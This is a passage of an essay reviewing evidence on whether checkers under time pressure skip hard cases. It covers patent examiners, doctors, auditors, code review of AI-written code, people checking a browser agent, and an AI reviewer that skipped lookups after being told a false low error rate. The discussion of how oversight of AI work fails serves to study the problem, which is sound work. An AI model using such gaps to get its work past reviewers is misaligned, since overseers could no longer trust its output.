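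The seven-point drop understates how much weaker the extra grants are, because it is an average over all the grants, most of which the examiner would have made anyway. The researchers estimate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the overall grant rate would be about 14 points lower, or 54%. If an examiner grants 54 applications out of 100 at GS-7 and 73 at GS-14, and half of the first 54 would pass both foreign offices, a seven-point drop in the average implies that only about four of the extra 19 would pass. With the smaller estimate of the effect on grants, which allows for experience, almost none would. This is a rough calculation, because inventors who apply in three places may not be typical, but it suggests that most of the extra patents were doubtful.

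In total, GS-7 hours for everyone would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

The main weakness of the design is that the last two promotions also bring the authority to sign off on decisions, so examiners get less supervision as well as less time. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where supervision doesn't formally change, though supervisors may relax informally. Frakes and Wasserman argue that examiners who were merely slacking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections, which fell while other kinds of rejection levelled off. This pattern looks more like people saving time than avoiding work, although the two are hard to separate completely.

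A bigger limitation for the variance claim is that the study doesn't measure how long each application needed. It is good evidence that checkers who are short of time check less and let more errors through, but it doesn't show that those errors were concentrated in the applications that were hardest to check. The low quality of the extra grants doesn't settle the fourth link either. A longer check would have rejected these applications, so we would expect them to be worse than average however difficulty varied across applications.

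### Why granting is the quicker way out

An examiner who runs out of time could wrongly grant or wrongly reject a patent, but the law favors granting. It presumes that an application is valid unless the Patent Office shows otherwise, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason for rejection is supposed to allow the patent.

Granting a patent also takes less work than rejecting an application. A notice of allowance needs essentially no justification, while a rejection has to set out its grounds. The applicant can then amend the claims or dispute the rejection, and the examiner has to deal with the reply, so even a vague, careless rejection usually means more work later.

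The quota adds to this. Examiners earn at most two credits, called "counts", per application. During most of the study period, they earned them for the first decision letter and for the final disposal, when the examiner allows the patent or the applicant gives up. A difficult application earns no more than an easy one in the same field. Examiners may average their hours over their caseload, but the Patent Office strongly encourages them to meet the quota every two weeks.

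A GS-14 examiner in artificial intelligence is allowed 23.4 hours per application, so the quota for two weeks of 80 working hours is about 3.4 applications. If one application needs 60 hours, the examiner has 20 hours left for the other 2.4, or a little over eight hours each. The examiner must then rush the others, miss the quota, or stop early on the hard application and grant it. The allowance is based on the field's average difficulty and doesn't account for how much difficulty varies between applications.

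The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that giving examiners more time might not be worth the cost, because few patents end up in court and judges can strike down the bad ones that do. Frakes and Wasserman redid the calculation with their own estimates of how many lawsuits more examination would prevent. They found that giving every examiner the hours allotted at grade GS-7 would save more in litigation than it would add to the payroll. If they are right, the examiners' shortcuts save the Patent Office less money than they cost everyone else.

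### Emergency doctors and easier patients

Patent examiners have little choice about which applications they get, but doctors in many emergency departments pick their next patient from a shared queue. This allows a more direct test of whether people under load choose easy cases. Diagnosing a patient differs from checking somebody else's work, but the temptation is similar.

*Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) uses data from over 90,000 visits to the emergency department of one large city hospital. A triage nurse recorded how severe each patient's condition was, and the patient then joined an electronic queue that all the doctors could see. The researchers used time stamps to work out how many patients each doctor was treating at any moment and who was waiting. Patients arrived at random, so a doctor's workload varied for reasons that had little to do with the next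 patient in the queue.

The researchers counted low-severity patients, who made up 18% of the total, as easy. Each additional patient already under a doctor's care raised by 18% the odds that the doctor would pick an easy patient next. A doctor who would choose an easy patient 18% of the time would do so about 33% of the time with five more patients under care.

This helped in the short run because, as in the queueing examples, the easy patients needed less time. The estimates imply that, at the average workload, their visits were a little over half as long as other patients'.

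Over the longer run, choosing easy patients was associated with worse performance. The researchers split the doctors into those with a stronger and a weaker tendency to choose easy patients as they got busier. Those with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient after allowing for severity, and they generated about 6% less billable work per patient. The published version of *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), which covers six years of data, reports that choosing easier patients seemed at first to raise the number treated per shift, but was associated with lower output once the researchers adjusted for case complexity. Easy cases were also associated with less learning, in that doctors' speed improved less.

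The long-run results are weaker evidence than the short-run one. Patients arrive at random, but doctors don't acquire their habits at random. A doctor who is slow with complicated cases may avoid them for that reason, in which case the slowness causes the avoidance. The data also come from a single hospital. (The paper includes laboratory experiments as well, but Gino, the fourth author, was responsible for those data and the other three say they never had the raw files. Gino had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data.)

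The harder patients stayed in the queue until the same doctor or a colleague picked them up, which KC and colleagues call "kicking the can down the road". A hospital can't clear a severe case by declaring the patient fine, so a doctor who avoided one only delayed the work. KC and colleagues measured speed and billing, so their results don't show whether the patients who waited came to harm. They cite a hospital study by Kuntz and colleagues in which deaths rose once occupancy passed about 92.5%, but that study concerns crowding in general, not the order in which doctors chose patients.

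Some of this avoidance may also have been sensible. If a doctor is already looking after eight patients, it is probably better for a colleague with two to take the next severe case. To tell sensible avoidance from the rest, we would need to know whether a less busy colleague was free each time a doctor passed over a hard case.

The nurse's label also made the hard cases easy to spot, and more than four fifths of patients fell outside the easy group. So the study supports the third link, that people under pressure put off difficult items, but only where they can see the difficulty in advance. It doesn't cover rare cases that look ordinary but take all day.

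### Radiologists who reorder their lists

In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) studied 2.4 million scan readings by radiologists. Scans were randomly assigned to each radiologist's queue, but radiologists could read them in a different order. They tended to bring forward scans they expected to finish quickly and scans similar to the one they had just read. More experienced radiologists reordered more.

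Reordering their queues made the radiologists slower. Radiologists might reorder more on difficult days, which would make reordering look harmful even if it wasn't. Because scans were assigned randomly, Ibanez and colleagues could use chance differences between queues to estimate the effect of reordering itself. Picking the shortest scans slowed the radiologists most. Grouping similar scans also slowed them when they did it themselves, but saved time when similar scans happened to arrive together.

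A likely reason is that radiologists spend time looking through the list for a quick case instead of reading scans. According to Health Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers calculated that reading the scans in order could have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%.

This is consistent with the earlier result that shortest-first gives the lowest average response time. That result concerns how long jobs wait and assumes that choosing the next job takes no time, whereas Ibanez and colleagues measured how long doctors took to read. An order that gets most results out sooner can still use more working hours. For human checkers, the time spent looking for easy cases reduces any gain from doing them first.

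The emergency doctors could leave a hard patient for someone else, but each radiologist had a separate queue, so one who put off a long scan would normally have to read it later in the shift. The study is good evidence that people prefer short tasks even when they have little to gain. It is weak evidence that errors get through, since the researchers analysed completion times and not diagnostic accuracy.

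### Software firms after adopting coding agents

The closest case to AI oversight is code review after a company starts using AI agents to write code. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, which sells a platform for tracking engineers' work. The August version of the working paper covers 718 firms. A November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026.

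Because firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't yet, a method known as difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. They argue that this is plausible because buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and trials, whose length has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

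The table shows the November results, as Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports them.

| Outcome | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
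| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

After a third more changes arrived, the review queue got longer, reviewers wrote more about each change, and firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it. If reviewers under pressure skipped what they couldn't get through, we would expect shorter reviews and fewer comments. Woodruff, who had argued two days earlier that most teams end up rubber-stamping AI code, withdrew that claim after reading the paper.

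I think this counts against the third link, but less than the 58% suggests. Like the times in the review logs, "active" review time here probably includes some waiting, for instance while the author fixes something. The labour figures may be a better guide to effort. Review labour rose by 43% and the number of changes by 36%, or about 6% more labour per change. Changes also got about 6% longer, so the labour per line hardly changed. If these estimates are comparable, reviewers read more code but didn't read it much more closely.

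In the earlier lognormal example, skipping the longest 5% of items cut the time per item by more than half. Reviewers here did not skip items on that scale, unless ordinary changes became much more demanding at the same time. Comments per line rose by about 30%, whereas they fell by more than half in the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied. This may be partly because companies can order staff to spend more time on review, while volunteer projects mostly can't.

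There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these results:

- The paper has no data on outages or other incidents. A bug report exists only if somebody notices the bug and files it, so a flaw that got past a tired reviewer might not show up for months. One engineer, out of 21 people the researchers interviewed, did describe outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.
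- Firms that pay for an analytics platform are probably more disciplined than most, as Woodruff points out.
- Agents changed the code as well as the workload. The August version reports that a larger share of changes needed revision. Longer reviews may therefore be a response to worse code, and we can't tell how the same reviewers would have treated the same code under the same load.
- The results are averages. A firm could review most changes more carefully and still wave through the few that would take days.

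Chen and Stratton's estimates have also changed. In August, they put the increase in lines of code at 30% and ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. In November, the figures were 44% and 13.7%. The later data include five more months of use, so the effect itself may have grown, but the review figures could also change again.

### Code written and software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that most of the extra code developers produce with AI tools doesn't turn into extra software. We might expect it to if reviewers simply approved everything. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers to records of their AI use and tracked their output as they adopted each new generation of tools. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, developers made 180% more commits, while the number of projects rose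 by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

*MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives figures for more of the intermediate steps. For developers using autocomplete and interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The gain therefore shrinks most before developers submit code for review. Presumably they discarded some of the extra lines as drafts and put others into larger pull requests.

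Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a low value that means neither can easily replace the other. In a standard production function with that elasticity and equal weight on both, 180% more AI input with the same human input would raise output by about 24%, and unlimited AI input would raise it by only 26%.

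This fits with people still checking the work, but it doesn't prove it. Human effort between a commit and a release includes deciding what to build, combining the pieces and distributing the result, as well as review. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a team that approved twice as much code without reading it might still put out one release a month. The study does suggest that code isn't going straight to users, which makes it less likely that teams are approving code unread on a large scale. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use did not.

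### Why examiners and firms respond differently

Patent examiners who have less time per application approve more of them, while reviewers at software firms who have more items to review let the queue grow. The two jobs differ in at least three ways that would push people in these directions, and I don't think the explanation is that engineers are more conscientious.

Patent examiners and software firms differ in who sets the pace of review. The Patent Office fixes the hours per application and counts the results every two weeks, so an examiner can't spend more time on a difficult application without falling behind on the others. The software firms in Chen and Stratton's data responded to the extra load by shifting labour into review, which the examiners couldn't do for themselves.

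The second difference is what happens to an item that nobody has finished checking. A pull request normally stays out of the product until someone approves it, so it waits if the reviewer runs out of time. A patent examiner who runs out of time is supposed to grant the patent. In the terms used earlier for time caps, the software firms hold the work by default and the Patent Office accepts it. Patent applications do wait, often for years, but the Office treats that as a failure, and in 2008 it described reducing the delay and the backlog as its biggest challenge. The emergency department is closer to the software firms, because a severe patient who isn't chosen stays on the list.

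The third is who bears the consequences of a mistake. A bad patent has almost no consequences for the examiner. Competitors pay for it in licence fees or in court, and customers pay too. The Patent Office does check a sample of each examiner's work, but it counts both unreasonable rejections and missed rejections as errors. A software firm bears the consequences of at least some of its own bugs, and the reviewer is often one of the people who will have to fix them. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. Relying on such reviewers also limits how quickly a firm can add more, since new hires don't know the code yet.

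These studies can't tell us which of the three matters most, because the jobs differ in all of them. I suspect the default matters a great deal, because it determines what happens even when nobody is paying attention. But a company can change its default. If it lets an agent's work go live after a day without objections, it has adopted the Patent Office's rule. And where the harm from AI errors falls on outsiders, as in the model by Catalini and colleagues, the company has less reason to keep work waiting for review.

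A software firm may also have a strong reason to shorten review. In a simulation that Woodruff describes, Chen and Stratton project that software output will be 57.8% higher by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% higher if review speeds up as fast as coding. Smaller changes and better tests could speed up review somewhat. Managers could also set a target for how quickly changes must merge, which would give reviewers something much like the examiners' quota. For the first few months, the two approaches would look the same on a dashboard.

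## Controlled experiments: what people and models check when time is short

Patent offices and software firms differ in so many ways that their records can't show which difference matters. In an experiment, a researcher can give similar groups the same work and change only the time limit, the stakes or what the checkers believe about the error rate. A researcher who also plants the errors knows which ones the checkers missed. Most older experiments of this kind tested auditors. Recent ones have tested people checking AI agents and an AI model checking another model's work.

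### Auditors short of time

Auditors can't examine every transaction, so they usually take a sample and compare each item with its supporting documents. An auditor in a hurry can take too small a sample or examine it carelessly. McDaniel (1990) measured both in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, where auditors looked for errors in a company's inventory records, such as missing or wrongly valued goods. Perry (2015) explains that the score for each task was the accuracy of the auditor's work multiplied by the adequacy of the sample. Accuracy and adequacy both fell under time pressure. Because the two are multiplied, an auditor who dropped to 80% on each would score 64%.

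The auditors' instructions affected what they left out. *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016) describes a result from McDaniel's earlier thesis. Auditors with a detailed list of steps skipped some steps entirely and finished the others, while those with looser instructions were more likely to do part of every step. A supervisor can see that a step is missing but may mistake a half-done step for a finished one.

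Time pressure doesn't affect all parts of a job equally. In *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention*, Braun (2000) gave auditors a main task, recording evidence of possible errors in inventory, and a secondary one, noticing signs of fraud. Auditors with less time did the main task as well as the others but did worse at noticing signs of fraud. A manager who measured only the main task would have missed the harm.

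In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, Bowrin and King (2010) tested 63 public accountants and found that time pressure hurt their performance more on a complex task than on a simple one. Each task had its own time limit, so the participants couldn't move time from one to the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people choose to neglect complex work when time is short.

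A tighter time limit can also help. Perry describes a 1997 experiment by Glover in which auditors judged the risk of errors in a client's accounts. Irrelevant details about the client pulled their judgements towards the middle of the scale, but less so when time was short, apparently because the auditors filtered those details out. Mocadlo describes a 2011 study by Low and Tan in which auditors tended to do better if they knew beforehand that time would be short, which suggests that predictable time pressure does less harm than unexpected pressure.

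### Whether risk protects an item

Cutting corners under time pressure does little harm if checkers do it only on safe items. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, tested whether auditors limit their shortcuts in this way. They varied the time budget and the risk of misstatement (an error in the accounts) between groups of auditors, and measured each auditor's propensity to take two shortcuts: stopping before finishing the selected sample and accepting doubtful evidence.

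According to Mocadlo, auditors on a tight budget were less likely to cut the sample when the risk of misstatement was higher. But they were equally willing to accept a dubious explanation from the client whether the risk was high or low.

Accepting doubtful evidence is closer to the variance claim than cutting a sample is. An auditor who cuts a sample drops items without having seen anything wrong with them, while an auditor with a doubtful explanation already knows that something needs more work and can either start an investigation of unknown length or accept the explanation. High risk did not discourage auditors from accepting it, but the experiment measured their propensity to take this shortcut, not whether they take it on real audits.

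Mocadlo observed what auditors did when two tasks shared one time limit. The 113 participants came from three large accounting firms and averaged about three years' experience. One task was to compare five sales with their invoices and shipping documents, which contained three planted errors. The other was to estimate what a company would owe to workers exposed to a hazardous chemical and compare the result with the company's own figure. A quick estimate used totals for the whole company. A better one split the data by size of claim, and the best split it by country as well.

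An auditor can't easily do the sales check superficially, because a reviewer can see whether the auditor has dealt with all five sales. But a quick estimate meets the formal requirement for an estimate, even if it is too crude to reveal a problem.

The instructions said that each task should take about ten minutes. Some auditors had 25 minutes for both tasks and the others had 15. All the auditors chose which task to do first, and 67 of the 113 started with the sales task. The table shows their average scores out of three.

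| Task done first | Task scored | With 25 minutes | With 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Sales | Estimate | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| Estimate | Sales | 2.16 | 1.19 |
| Estimate | Estimate | 2.21 | 1.93 |

Among auditors who began with the sales task, only the estimate score fell. Among those who began with the estimate, the sales score fell more than the estimate score, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple explanation is that auditors do worse on the second task when time runs out. The estimate would then have been at risk more often only because a modest majority left it until last.

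That choice was easy to influence. When the instructions described the sales first, 77% of auditors started with the sales, compared with 42% when the instructions described the estimate first. A manager might therefore protect time for a difficult check just by listing it first. However, the auditors chose their own order, so the scores don't prove that changing it would improve the work.

Telling some of the auditors that the account behind the estimate had a high risk of misstatement did much less. It made no significant difference to which task they did first or how well they did it. Among those who read the warning and still began with the sales, the shorter limit cut the average time on the estimate from about six minutes to less than two, but the time on the sales only from 12.6 minutes to 11.6. Just over half of the participants could recall both risk ratings afterwards, so this is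 weak evidence about how auditors treat risk that they have taken in, but better evidence that a "high risk" label on a file isn't enough.

Even with 25 minutes, these auditors spent twice as long on the sales as on the estimate, and under pressure they kept doing the slower sales task properly. The patent examiners similarly cut back on obviousness rejections, where a missed one was hard to notice. This suggests revising the third link of the variance claim to say that checkers may save time wherever a shallow check looks like a thorough one, often but not necessarily in the hard cases.

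Mocadlo also cites a finding by Griffith and colleagues that 68.6% of the deficiencies in US audit inspection reports for 2007 and 2008 involved subjective tasks such as estimates. This is some support for the fourth link, that neglected items hold more than their share of errors, but we would need to know how much of the inspected work was subjective to be sure.

### People who check an AI agent

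Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked.

Among the runs that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Half of the participants in those runs noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

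Several people noticed a possible problem but skipped the check that would have settled it, much like the auditors who accepted a dubious explanation. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which defeated the purpose of the task, but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list was also the slowest to use, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

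For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the agent's full log and compared this display with the old one. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with a timer that turned red after five minutes. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

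| Outcome | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time before accepting one | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting one | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, but only because two people using the old display had rejected right answers. People caught no more errors with the new display, though they were about 15% faster when they caught one and noticeably more confident when they missed one. All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

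People who missed an error had looked for almost as long as people who found one, but they had often checked things that were easy to settle, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, while the error was elsewhere. A log of review times would show a four-minute review in either case. This is another reason to doubt that logs can identify skipping, since a checker can spend a normal amount of time on an item and still skip the difficult part.

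The five-minute limit was the same for both displays, so the study doesn't show what effect time pressure had. The limit may have hidden long searches, because catching an error with the old display took four and a half minutes on average. Participants might also do worse in ordinary work. Several said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life. A good agent would also be wrong much less than half the time, and research on visual search that Lijo cites has found that people often miss rare targets.

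### An AI reviewer that does its sums

Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired, would still skip checks in the way his model of checking predicted. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received one-page briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Each brief had either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two swapped digits.

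The reviewer could look up one line at a time in the companies' official filings, and nine lookups were enough to check everything. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth making if the chance of an error was above 4.5%.

When the instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, where a full check takes 27 minutes and checking nothing loses an expected 30, the reviewer checked everything in just over half of them, and at 10% and above, in all of them. In 96% of the reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine, whereas the mathematical model had predicted a gradual increase in effort.

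Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 draft briefs, 30% of which had an error, but told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the twelve wrong figures, so 22.5% of the briefs passed with an error. When the same reviewer knew the true rate, it missed none. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved an average of about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors it let through were equivalent to 135 minutes per brief.

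Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of another 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and seven errors got through. Every time the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored fault detection. For an overseer, leaving out a doubtful error rate may therefore work better than adding a caution about it.

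The same problem could arise even if the reviewer knew the drafter's average error rate exactly. Suppose a drafter is wrong 30% of the time on an unusual tenth of its briefs and never on the rest, so its overall error rate is 3%. A reviewer that knew only this average, and behaved like the one in the experiment, would check few of the unusual briefs, although a full check of each would be well worth doing. To avoid this, someone has to be able to tell which briefs are unusual, which is the second link of the variance claim in a different form.

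In a separate part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups. With one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have found. With three it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. Across the three budgets, it caught 89% of errors in which the draft had used another company's figure, which are visible on the page because the same number appears twice in the brief. It caught only 44% to 67% of each other kind, which required a look at the source. The gap must have been wider at one and three lookups, since nine lookups caught every error.

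### Whether cheap checkers remove the problem

People who doubt the variance claim can argue that uneven verification costs stop mattering once checking is cheap enough. Lijo's experiment lends this some support. The three-minute checking time was invented for the test, and the more than 500 sessions cost $9.27 in total at list prices, or less than two cents each. A brief that needed sixty times as much work would cost about a dollar to check, which is trivial next to a mistake that wastes ten hours. An organisation facing those costs should tell its AI reviewer to check everything. The reviewer would probably comply, since the one in the experiment checked every line of all 20 drafts when it had no information about the drafter.

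But the instructions have to weigh checking time and missed errors realistically. If a hard case needed 540 lookups and each still counted as three minutes, a full check would take 27 hours. A missed error counts as only ten hours, so under these instructions the reviewer should skip the case even if the draft was certain to be wrong. A company could create this problem by accident if it based its AI reviewers' budget per item on the typical item.

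Quick lookups also help only if enough of them settle the question. Every error in this experiment was a number that the reviewer could compare with an official document. In the obfuscated arguments described earlier, each step may look sound no matter how many times a model reads it. Other checks require an experiment, a site visit or an expert's opinion, so the AI's reading time is a small part of the total effort.

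At the stated prices, the extra review wasn't worth its cost when Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the drafts. That model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having the stronger model check the drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having it write the briefs alone, with no errors in either case. If the 140 briefs count as independent, the drafter's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence.

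These results come from one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions. The planted errors may have been easier to find than natural ones. At the 2% error rate, none of the drafts had an error, and at 5% only one did, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about what the reviewer misses when errors are rare.

### A direct test of uneven costs

The auditing experiments mostly change how much time people have, and Lijo's experiment changes the stated error rate or the number of lookups. None of them holds average difficulty fixed while changing how widely difficulty varies, which a direct test of the variance claim requires.

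Such a test could give two groups of checkers three hours to check twelve items that need four hours in total. In one group's batch, each item takes 20 minutes. In the other's, eleven items take 10 minutes each and one takes 130. If errors are spread evenly across the items, the uneven batch should be easier to cover, as in the earlier batch of twenty, because a checker who starts with the short items leaves one unchecked instead of three.

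The uneven group would lose that advantage if, for example, people spent an hour on the hard case and then rushed the short items, or approved the hard case without admitting that they hadn't finished checking it. Labelling the hard case for half of the checkers would show how much the result depends on predicting which case is hard, and paying some of them by the item would show how much it depends on the quota.

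If 70% of checkers find a given planted error in the even batch and 50% find it in the uneven one, the test would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using AI reviewers could be far cheaper. A version of Lijo's task could mix ordinary briefs with a few that need hundreds of lookups, and give the reviewer one budget for the whole batch.

Planted errors can't test the fourth link, because the researcher decides where to put them. Testing it requires errors that arise naturally during the work. Lijo planned to test the reviewer on natural errors too, but the drafter didn't make any.

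## Surveys: what auditors and programmers say they skip

An auditor can sign for a check without doing it and leave a record that looks complete, and people in an experiment know that a researcher is watching. Researchers have therefore surveyed auditors about their shortcuts since the early 1980s, and in 2026 two teams asked programmers how AI has changed the way they review code. The answers depend on honesty and memory, but they can reveal skipped checks that logs don't show and why people skip them.

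### The time budget of an audit

Before an audit begins, a manager or partner approves a time budget and a work programme that lists the tests to perform. Staff sign off each step as they finish it. In *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls*, Pierce and Sweeney (2003) point out that a firm can measure hours much more easily than audit quality, so it may focus too much on hours. When the work takes longer than the budget allows, auditors can overrun, ask for more hours, finish in their own time without recording it, or do less of the work.

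Researchers ask most about premature sign-off, in which an auditor signs for a required step without completing it or noting the omission, when no other step covers the same ground. Other shortcuts include shrinking a sample and accepting a client's weak explanation. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, a survey of Big Four auditors in the UK, treats deadlines as a possible cause of shortcuts, separate from time budgets.

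### What auditors admit

Otley and Pierce (1996), in *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, surveyed every audit senior (the grade above junior) in three of the largest firms in Ireland, and 260 replied. According to Pierce and Sweeney, 36% said they at least sometimes reduced the quality of their work to meet a tight budget, and 54% at least sometimes worked unrecorded hours. Sixty per cent had signed off a step prematurely at some point.

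A second paper from the same year, Otley and Pierce's *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), found that shortcuts and similar behaviour increased sharply as budgets came to seem unattainable. This is one of the few findings about the effect of variance itself. If shortcuts are rare under a slightly tight budget and common under an impossible one, ten jobs that each run slightly over budget could produce fewer shortcuts than nine comfortable jobs and one that can't be finished within budget. This is an inference, because the researchers asked how attainable budgets seemed and didn't compare jobs with and without a hard step.

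Pierce and Sweeney repeated many of the questions in 1999 with second- and third-year trainees at four of the Big Five firms in Ireland. They sent 316 questionnaires and received 130 usable replies.

| Shortcut | Trainees who took it at least sometimes |
|---|---|
| Accepting a weak explanation from the client | 43% |
| Reviewing the client's documents superficially | 43% |
| Choosing less troublesome items for a sample | 36% |
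| Relying too much on the client's own work | 31% |
| Failing to research an accounting principle | 29% |
| Copying last year's documentation without allowing for changes | 29% |
| Signing off a step prematurely | 24% |
| Doing less work on a step than seemed reasonable | 21% |
| Shrinking a sample without noting it | 15% |

The share who cut quality specifically to meet a tight budget was 19%, about half the earlier figure, but shortcuts overall were no less common. Pierce and Sweeney conclude that something other than tight budgets was driving the shortcuts. *Time Pressure, Training Activities and Dysfunctional Auditor Behaviour* raises the possibility that some auditors accept weak explanations because they lack the competence to challenge them. If so, hard cases would be at risk even if auditors had plenty of time.

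### Tedious steps and troublesome items

Premature sign-off seems to fall largely on routine work. In the 1999 survey, 63% of trainees said it happened at least sometimes in tests of internal controls (the client's own safeguards against error), 58% in comparing recorded expenses with invoices, and only 26% in work on cash. Controls and expenses also ranked highest in the earlier Irish survey. Checking expenses is usually more repetitive than difficult. In Raghunathan's *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (1991), the reasons auditors gave most often were a lack of time and a belief that the step wasn't essential. Much premature sign-off may therefore come from auditors privately deciding to drop work they consider harmless to skip.

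Choosing less troublesome items for a sample is much closer to the variance claim. Suppose 5% of a client's invoices are troublesome and contain 30% of the errors. A random sample of 60 would include about three of them. If the auditor swaps those three for easier ones, the sample excludes the invoices that contain 30% of the errors, but the file still shows 60 checked invoices and the hours don't reveal the swap. More than a third of the trainees admitted to doing this at least sometimes, which supports the third link of the claim, that people under pressure skip hard cases. But the questionnaire didn't cover what made an item troublesome or whether such items contained more errors.

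### What inspectors find

In IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions reported at least one significant departure from auditing standards in 35% of the listed-company audits they inspected, up from 26% in 2022 but below the 47% of 2014. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the US regulator found auditors had gathered too little evidence in 8% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2025, compared with 26% in 2023. At two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, the rate was about a third, and the most common faults were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports auditors relied on.

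The inspectors' list doesn't match the areas where trainees said premature sign-off was most common. One likely reason is that inspectors work mainly from the audit file, where a falsely signed step can look finished but they can see a thin justification for an estimate. The US regulator also selects most of the audits it inspects based on risk, so its results aren't typical of all audits. The comparison suggests that auditors skip some dull steps entirely and do some difficult ones superficially, and that inspectors mostly catch the superficial work.

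Neither source shows how much harm follows. IFIAR says a finding doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Pierce and Sweeney noted in 2003 that nobody had studied the consequences of these shortcuts for audit firms or the profession, although surveys had been showing them for more than 20 years.

### How much people hold back

Auditors have good reason to understate their own misconduct. In the 1999 survey, 24% said they at least sometimes signed off prematurely, but 60% said auditors in general did. The 60% figure may be too high, because several respondents can have the same careless colleague in mind.

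Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (summarised in American Accounting Association, 1997) measured the understatement with a different method, randomized response, which hides what any one person has admitted. In one version, a chance device picks either the sensitive question or a harmless one, and only the participant sees which. Suppose it picks the sensitive question 70% of the time and otherwise asks whether the participant was born between January and June. Out of 100 people, about 15 will say yes because of their birthday. If 50 say yes in all, the other 35 come from the 70 who got the sensitive question, so about half of people have done what it asks about.

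With this method, more than 78% of auditors admitted to at least one premature sign-off, and the average was almost ten in a year. Auditors who answered directly reported significantly fewer. Pierce and Sweeney cite another US survey, which didn't use this method, in which only 25% admitted ever signing off prematurely. Differences between surveys may therefore reflect how safe people felt answering as well as how they behaved.

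Even an honest answer describes a respondent's habit, not which particular items they skipped. An auditor who signs for 1,000 steps a year and skips ten has skipped 1% of them, which could be trivial or serious depending on which ten.

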